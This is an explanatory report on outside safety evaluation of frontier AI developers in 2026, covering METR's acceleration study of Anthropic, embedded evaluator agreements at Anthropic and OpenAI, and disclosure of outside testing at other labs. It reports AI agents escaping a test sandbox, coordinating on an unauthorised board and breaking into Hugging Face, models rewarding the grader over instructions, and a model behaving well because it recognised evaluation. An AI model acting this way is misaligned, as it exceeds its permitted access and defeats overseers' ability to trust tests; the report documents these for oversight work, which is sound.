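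METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report. The four companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had with its GPT-5.6 Sol report, which OpenAI's staff had to approve.

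The companies still had a lot of protection. Any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

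METR disclosed all this itself and explained that its work depends on good relations with developers. The lack of comparisons is a serious loss, because the average risk across four companies is of little use to someone who wants to know which company has the weakest monitoring. It also gives the weakest company less reason to improve. METR called for clearer disclosure rules for future assessments and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

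### Anthropic's account of its own risks

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues that the dangers from its current models are acceptably low. METR has reviewed the part about automated research, where the worry is that AI could speed up the development of better AI until safety work cannot keep up. In its February report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still have been low.

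METR could also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

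None of this makes the public statement false, but readers would have thought Anthropic was further below a doubling, and more certain of that, than it was. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Nobody could have discovered this without the private version, even by testing a model.

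METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

On the same day, METR published a larger study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing records, staff numbers, internal surveys and measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains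 its models. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa notes that most of the team, but not everyone, shared this view.

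The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For example, if a score rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9, meaning that one year now brought almost two years of progress at the earlier rate.

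This ratio depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the 10 points came from an unusually slow period and the company's normal pace was 13, the same 19 points would mean a speed-up of only about 1.5. METR gives an unusually slow start at Anthropic as one reason its figure may be too high.

Anthropic had already published its own estimates. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR said its figure was higher because it had included data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

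| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | the company's own assessment, as thezvi reports it |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | fewer unreleased models |
| METR, main calculation | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI scores with newer unreleased models |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | the same approach with different assumptions |
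| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 | a wider set of models |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) | all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

The figures from METR and the Opus 5.5 system card are consistent, because "at least 1.5" includes 1.9. METR supplied a central estimate, a range and a judgement about the causes, but not an independent measurement. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded on its own index. A mistake in those scores would also affect METR's estimate.

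The confidence interval covers error in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 came mostly from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be little acceleration to explain. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

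Even a reliable index would cover only part of the work. AECI is weighted towards tasks that a program can check, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Gains on such tasks may not carry over to deciding which experiment to run. However, METR noted that some growth rates had recently increased further and that the index had at times understated practical progress.

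### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had mattered a great deal in late 2025. On the simplest reading of those numbers, without AI Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. METR called its estimate of AI's share very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share either.

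In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Staff also said AI mostly assisted human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, though they saw early signs of it doing so.

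In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with the company as a whole becoming twice as productive. For example, a ten-day project might involve five days of writing code and five days of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the coding takes less than half a day but the wait stays the same, so the project takes about 5.4 days and is finished about 1.8 times as fast.

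Waiting of this kind could limit how far the acceleration goes. METR looked for such bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no convincing evidence that any would take effect within 12 months. But it changed its mind several times as it got more detailed information, and was not confident in the result. Without a bottleneck, better models could speed up the research that produces the next ones, and progress could accelerate further.

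### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their arrangement let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the public version, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it did both at the top of the report.

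Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended them more fully in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up might show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

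The safety argument for secrecy is reasonable, because publishing instructions for going faster could worsen the problem the warning describes. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

Readers can still check some of the work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers which conclusions rest on hidden material. Readers can also test the released models. thezvi points out that those models alone would also fit a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos and the old pace otherwise. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce their scores. The hidden material also includes estimates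 of progress in algorithms and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers largely have to trust METR on how much of the speed-up comes from AI and how likely it is to continue.

This is close to Apollo's idea of an outsider who studies confidential information and reports a conclusion. It works best when any competent reviewer would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed. That supports Cotra's case for publishing the evidence. If Anthropic cannot safely publish it, a second evaluator or a government institute could read the full report in confidence and say whether it agrees. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the company, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

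Another weakness of the voluntary arrangement was that Anthropic could drop checks. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, according to Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed the change and a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

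Anthropic was also left to decide the consequences. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under that policy.

### Employee-level access

On 12 September, while METR was working on this study, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In it, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and named METR as a suitable choice. Sam Altman soon backed the same idea for OpenAI. McCandlish says the November study began well before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it.

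The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions in *Our approach to risk assessment*: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. By then Anthropic had become more accommodating, according to a source cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

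The next day the company announced the agreement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their remit covers risks, incidents and the company's practices as well as its models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The press reports give no end date for the arrangement.

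METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. As written, these terms are a clear improvement on those of the November study, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public.

How much it helps in practice depends on the categories. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. NDTV describes the same three as off limits to METR altogether, which would be a stricter rule. If the list is complete, Anthropic would find it hard to justify removing estimates of algorithmic progress a second time. But the company also says in its announcement that it cannot share compute and training information publicly, and much of the evidence on acceleration is of that kind.

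METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, on terms similar to METR's. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

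### Can six people cover the company?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He also expected six evaluators with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. He still preferred the agreement to none, but called it a pilot.

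METR's own study took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and addressed essentially one question. A team of six could put in the same effort in under five weeks, so it might manage about ten studies of that size a year if it did nothing else. That is enough to investigate several important claims thoroughly, but far too little to watch every training run, internal deployment and incident. The estimate is generous, because two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR.

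Krell is therefore right that the team cannot vouch for the whole company. But auditors in other fields also examine only samples, which can still reveal negligence if the auditors choose them and the company cannot predict the choice. METR's freedom to decide what to examine and to question staff in private may matter more than the size of its team. Even with 60 evaluators, the comparison with banks would have a weakness, because Anthropic chose METR and banks do not choose their examiners.

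Krell proposed judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. If METR's estimate is right, those models are improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, and a team that stays at six will soon have much more to review.

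## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. According to Mother Jones, two came from METR and one from another nonprofit, and they had two days on site at first. OpenAI later invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. The researchers studied what the agents had done, how the agents had reasoned and how they had worked together.

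The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, far more than the team could read. If all three researchers had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

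METR reported in August that the attackers were apparently more interested in understanding how the test's scorer worked than in stealing the answers. A person can check this kind of finding by reading the messages that an AI reader cites. But if the AI reader overlooked an important message, nobody would know to look for it, so the investigation supports what it found better than it rules out anything worse.

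The incident also strengthened the case for bringing in outside evaluators earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

### The summer pilot by METR and Redwood

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also ran a pilot review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher. CNA reports that the researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

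The pilot found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. The findings describe the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while the two researchers worked.

The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers can't tell how much is missing. In its later study of Anthropic, METR could at least warn readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence.

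Some secrecy was reasonable, since details of flaws in a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But disclosing that OpenAI had cut a passage would not help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's principles

On 12 September, after Amodei made his pledge for Anthropic, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The phrase doesn't specify what that access would include. Employees can usually search internal documents, read colleagues' discussions and ask people they don't know in other teams for help, but no employee sees everything.

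OpenAI published its principles for assessors ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. Much of it depends on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test. For Alder, one claim might be that the company's monitors catch at least 95% of the model's attempts to switch off logging. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as letting its staff use Alder. It must also state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

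The document lists four areas for assessment. One is the safety cases, from training to public release. Assessors would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the case, and whether the training rewarded deception or reward hacking. Another is a model's safeguards, which assessors would attack with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how the system works. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

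Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also calls for evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This gives evaluators something definite to test. The main weakness is that the developer writes the claims. If Alder's safety case covered logging but left out the model's access to passwords, an evaluator who tested only the claims would miss that access. OpenAI's principles partly address this by inviting evaluators to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it has missed, but evaluators need broad enough access to do so.

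Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research institute GovAI published the day before OpenAI's principles, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. GovAI wants assessors to start with how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

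### The four agreements of November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. California had sued OpenAI over its safety practices the same week.

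Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Apollo will ask whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable. One reason to study training is that, in Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured what the grader seemed to reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on.

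METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of the monitors. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

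Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests more than its models, studying how well its alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If the evaluations miss much of this behavior, the reassuring results in OpenAI's system cards would deserve less trust, whichever model they describe. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of any of the four agreements.

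Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. It will analyse models during training to help OpenAI find and correct faults, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for this work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, and may be useful mainly for making the models safer.

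| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would its safeguards detect this? | What is going wrong inside a model as it trains? | What misbehaviour occurred in the largest reinforcement learning run, and what did OpenAI miss? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture bad behaviour? |
| Team | Six people | Interpretability researchers | Size not specified | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
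| Length | Four months | Not specified | Not specified | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | At first, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
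| Contact with staff | Approved employees; OpenAI must be brought in before substantive talks with others | Works with OpenAI's researchers; rules not specified | Not specified | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Right to publish | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Will publish lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Own report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

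Apollo's team of six, working full time for four months, would put in about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times the effort of METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic. Apollo has four questions to cover and METR had one, so the effort per question would be roughly the same. Transluce has much less time, but it plans to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access. The details of that follow-up are not yet settled.

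### What the evaluators may publish

The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The new agreements are better for evaluators. Transluce has editorial control over its report. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce will state publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

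OpenAI may still request broad redactions from Transluce's report, covering "intellectual property and other non-public information", and most of what an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce describes these as requests but does not say that it may refuse them. METR's agreement with Anthropic, made a month earlier, limits redactions to narrowly defined categories.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but miss half the deception in an unreleased one that staff already use. The public report could include only the first result, although the second would matter more. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

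The same committee hears disputes between Transluce and OpenAI over access or redactions. Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. It can also go directly to the committee, bypassing the managers whose work it is assessing. The terms Transluce lists do not include the power to delay a training run or a release.

### Attestation

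Employees can tell an evaluator things that no document records, but they may be mistaken or know only part of the facts. OpenAI handles this through attestation, a formal statement confirming what an evaluator has learned in conversation. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

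Suppose an engineer at Alder's developer tells an evaluator that the monitors were off for two weeks in October. Under the same rule, the evaluator could ask the company to attest to this, and could publish it if the company agreed. It could also search the monitoring logs and, if it found a two-week gap, report the gap on that evidence, although the company might still ask for redactions.

If the company declined to attest and the logs were unavailable, the evaluator could not publish what the engineer had said. It could report that the company had declined to attest and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers might learn that the evaluator could not establish whether monitoring had been continuous, but they would not learn that the engineer had said it wasn't.

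The rule prevents an outside team from publishing office rumour as fact, and the right to report a refusal discourages the company from refusing. The rule works best when records exist and the evaluator may see them, and worst for information that only employees have, such as whether a manager told a team to ignore a warning. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source, because the evaluator has to tell the company what it heard. If only a few approved employees could have known about the October gap, the company could probably guess who mentioned it.

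### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz also concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's commitment, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that OpenAI had given them access voluntarily.

The most practical criticism is that evaluators have limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That might well deter employees from raising safety concerns. Von Arx said that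 interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, which is hard to do when the company has chosen whom they may interview.

None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reports and safety cases tend to record what a company decided, while the messages may show who objected, which ideas the team dropped, and which problems everyone treated as normal. Without the messages, evaluators can still test a model thoroughly, but they will find it harder to discover problems that nobody wrote up in a report.

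Von Arx and others also objected to the narrow scope of the work. METR's first assessment covers one training run, and Transluce's covers selected tests. None of the four focuses mainly on what OpenAI's internal agents have permission to do, which is one of GovAI's three starting points, but Apollo will look at how models behave in internal use. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that embedded auditing would not achieve its aims if auditors were "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it.

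A narrow scope can help, because a small team that examines one training run in depth may learn more than one that spends six weeks looking across a large company. METR's study of Anthropic was also useful because it concentrated on one question. The worry is about who sets the scope. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI can refuse Apollo information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI could invoke any of these grounds honestly, but it could also use them to withhold most of what it might prefer to hide.

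OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. A spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list and seek statements confirming what they had heard informally.

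The industry has no accepted standard, as OpenAI says, but several detailed proposals were available by November, including those from GovAI, Apollo and METR. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Anthropic had no settled standard either when it gave METR wider access in October. The lack of a standard is a good reason to begin with a pilot, but it does not explain why this pilot is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement.

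Trade secrets are a more convincing explanation. Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Some of these evaluators work for several competing developers. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments accordingly cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a secure on-site environment. Company devices and controlled premises reduce the risk of copied files, but evaluators still leave with whatever they remember. A list of approved staff limits how much they learn, but it also limits what they can find. OpenAI could partly offset this by letting any employee contact the evaluators in confidence about safety, while keeping its restrictions on files and code.

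### The dismissed researchers

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They faced accusations of mishandling confidential information, including in their dealings with METR. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI.

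Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their job mandates in dealing with outside parties. They said that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they then stood. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

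They also denied leaking material for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Separately, Wang said she had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but the IT department had not acted. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she said, she told the executive within minutes. The researchers had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

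The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may hold evidence that contradicts it. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for passing on secrets, even to a safety organisation. But if the rules were as unsettled as the three describe, other employees would have struggled to know what they could safely tell METR, and some would have said nothing.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. The first fear proved wrong, as OpenAI signed another agreement with METR. The approved lists and narrow scopes lend some support to the second, though OpenAI might have imposed them anyway to protect its secrets. The three also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The attestation process partly does this by setting out what evaluators may publish, but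 employees also need to know what they may say to an evaluator without risking their jobs.

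## Releases with little documented outside testing: Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Transluce can tell the public what access OpenAI refused it, but for many frontier models from other developers, it is hard to find out whether any outsider tested them before release. If a developer's safety document doesn't mention outside testing, it may not be clear whether none took place or the developer chose not to disclose it, as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 showed.

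### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. On 3 April, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that Google had not published one because it considered the release "experimental". The remark is quoted in *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised at the Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to PauseAI, Google did not answer direct questions about whether UK AISI had taken part in the testing.

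Google published the model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch, and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Readers could not tell whether outsiders had tested the model earlier and Google had left this out, or whether they had finished only after the public could use the model.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the late card and its missing red-teaming results suggested Google "hadn’t finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He said Google might instead have a new policy of holding back results until a model was available to all its users. The original text of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives this second explanation some support, because it shows that Google planned to publish its detailed technical report only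 after the 2.5 models became generally available. But calling the model a preview did not make it safer for the people outside Google who were already using it.

### What Google does now

Google has since published its documents closer to launch. The Gemini 3 Pro model card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) both date from November 2025, the month the model came out. The model card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026, the same month as the model.

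The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, lists four subjects that outsiders tested for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro: cyberattacks, sabotage of AI research, strategic deception, and manipulation (including radicalisation and harm to democracy). The list draws partly on the report for Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders may not have repeated all the tests on the newer model.

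In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. Apollo's list of its work for system cards does not include Google, so Apollo may have tested Gemini 3 without its findings being made public.

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". Where no law requires this, Google decides whether it is appropriate.

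### Meta and xAI

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Apollo tested a near-final version and found record evaluation awareness. The model often identified Apollo's scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta published this finding in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, although the finding made the low deception rates in the same report less convincing. Meta has promised that its reports will also cover where its evaluations fell short.

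Meta also tested the model with PropensityBench, a set of high-pressure scenarios designed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta's own scientists ran the test, so it was internal. Using someone else's scenarios makes it harder for a developer to choose easy ones, but Meta still controlled how it ran the test and what it reported.

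Google and Meta have had more outside scrutiny than these documents show. Both took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, and Irregular tested the hacking abilities of Gemini and Muse Spark 1.1, as the break-ins during its exercises confirmed.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. xAI said it had carried out internal evaluations. The card followed on 20 August. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company cited third-party testing for its conclusion that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. But the company's greatest concern was biology, where it found that the model significantly exceeded human experts.

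According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI had outside evaluators test whether an early snapshot of this later model refused the requests it was meant to refuse. Further training can change how a model refuses, so the result may not apply to the released version. For Grok 4.5, xAI cited third-party public benchmarks alongside its own evaluations. If xAI ran these benchmarks itself, they have the same limitation as PropensityBench.

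### The record for recent models

In the table, "none disclosed" means that the Future of Life Institute found no evaluation of that subject in the developer's documents, though a test may still have taken place. "Unclear" means that the evidence is inconclusive.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Outside testers | Subject of outside tests | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, named in December | Cyberattacks, sabotage of AI research, deception, manipulation | Scope described; detailed findings unclear |
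| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | By early June 2026 | Apollo Research | Deceptive behaviour | Yes, at least in summary |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Refusals, on an early snapshot | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Unclear | None disclosed | No evaluation of cyberattacks, AI research or misalignment | No |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | February 2026, a technical report | None disclosed | No evaluation of AI research or misalignment; one cyber benchmark score | No |
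| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Unclear | None disclosed | No evaluation of cyberattacks, AI research or misalignment | No |

The Chinese developer Z.ai wrote in its technical report for GLM-5 that the model solved 43.2% of CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real software. Readers may learn little about risk from this score, because Z.ai presented it as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion about whether the model was safe to release.

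A lack of published test results is weaker evidence that no testing took place for Chinese developers than for American ones. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation because publishing voluntary safety documents is mainly an American and European custom. A Chinese company might test a model, or show it to an official, without telling the public. The reviewers still criticized companies that leave extreme risks to the government, and called full deference to official guidance "complete passivity".

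It is unclear whether outsiders tested three later models before release: Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026.

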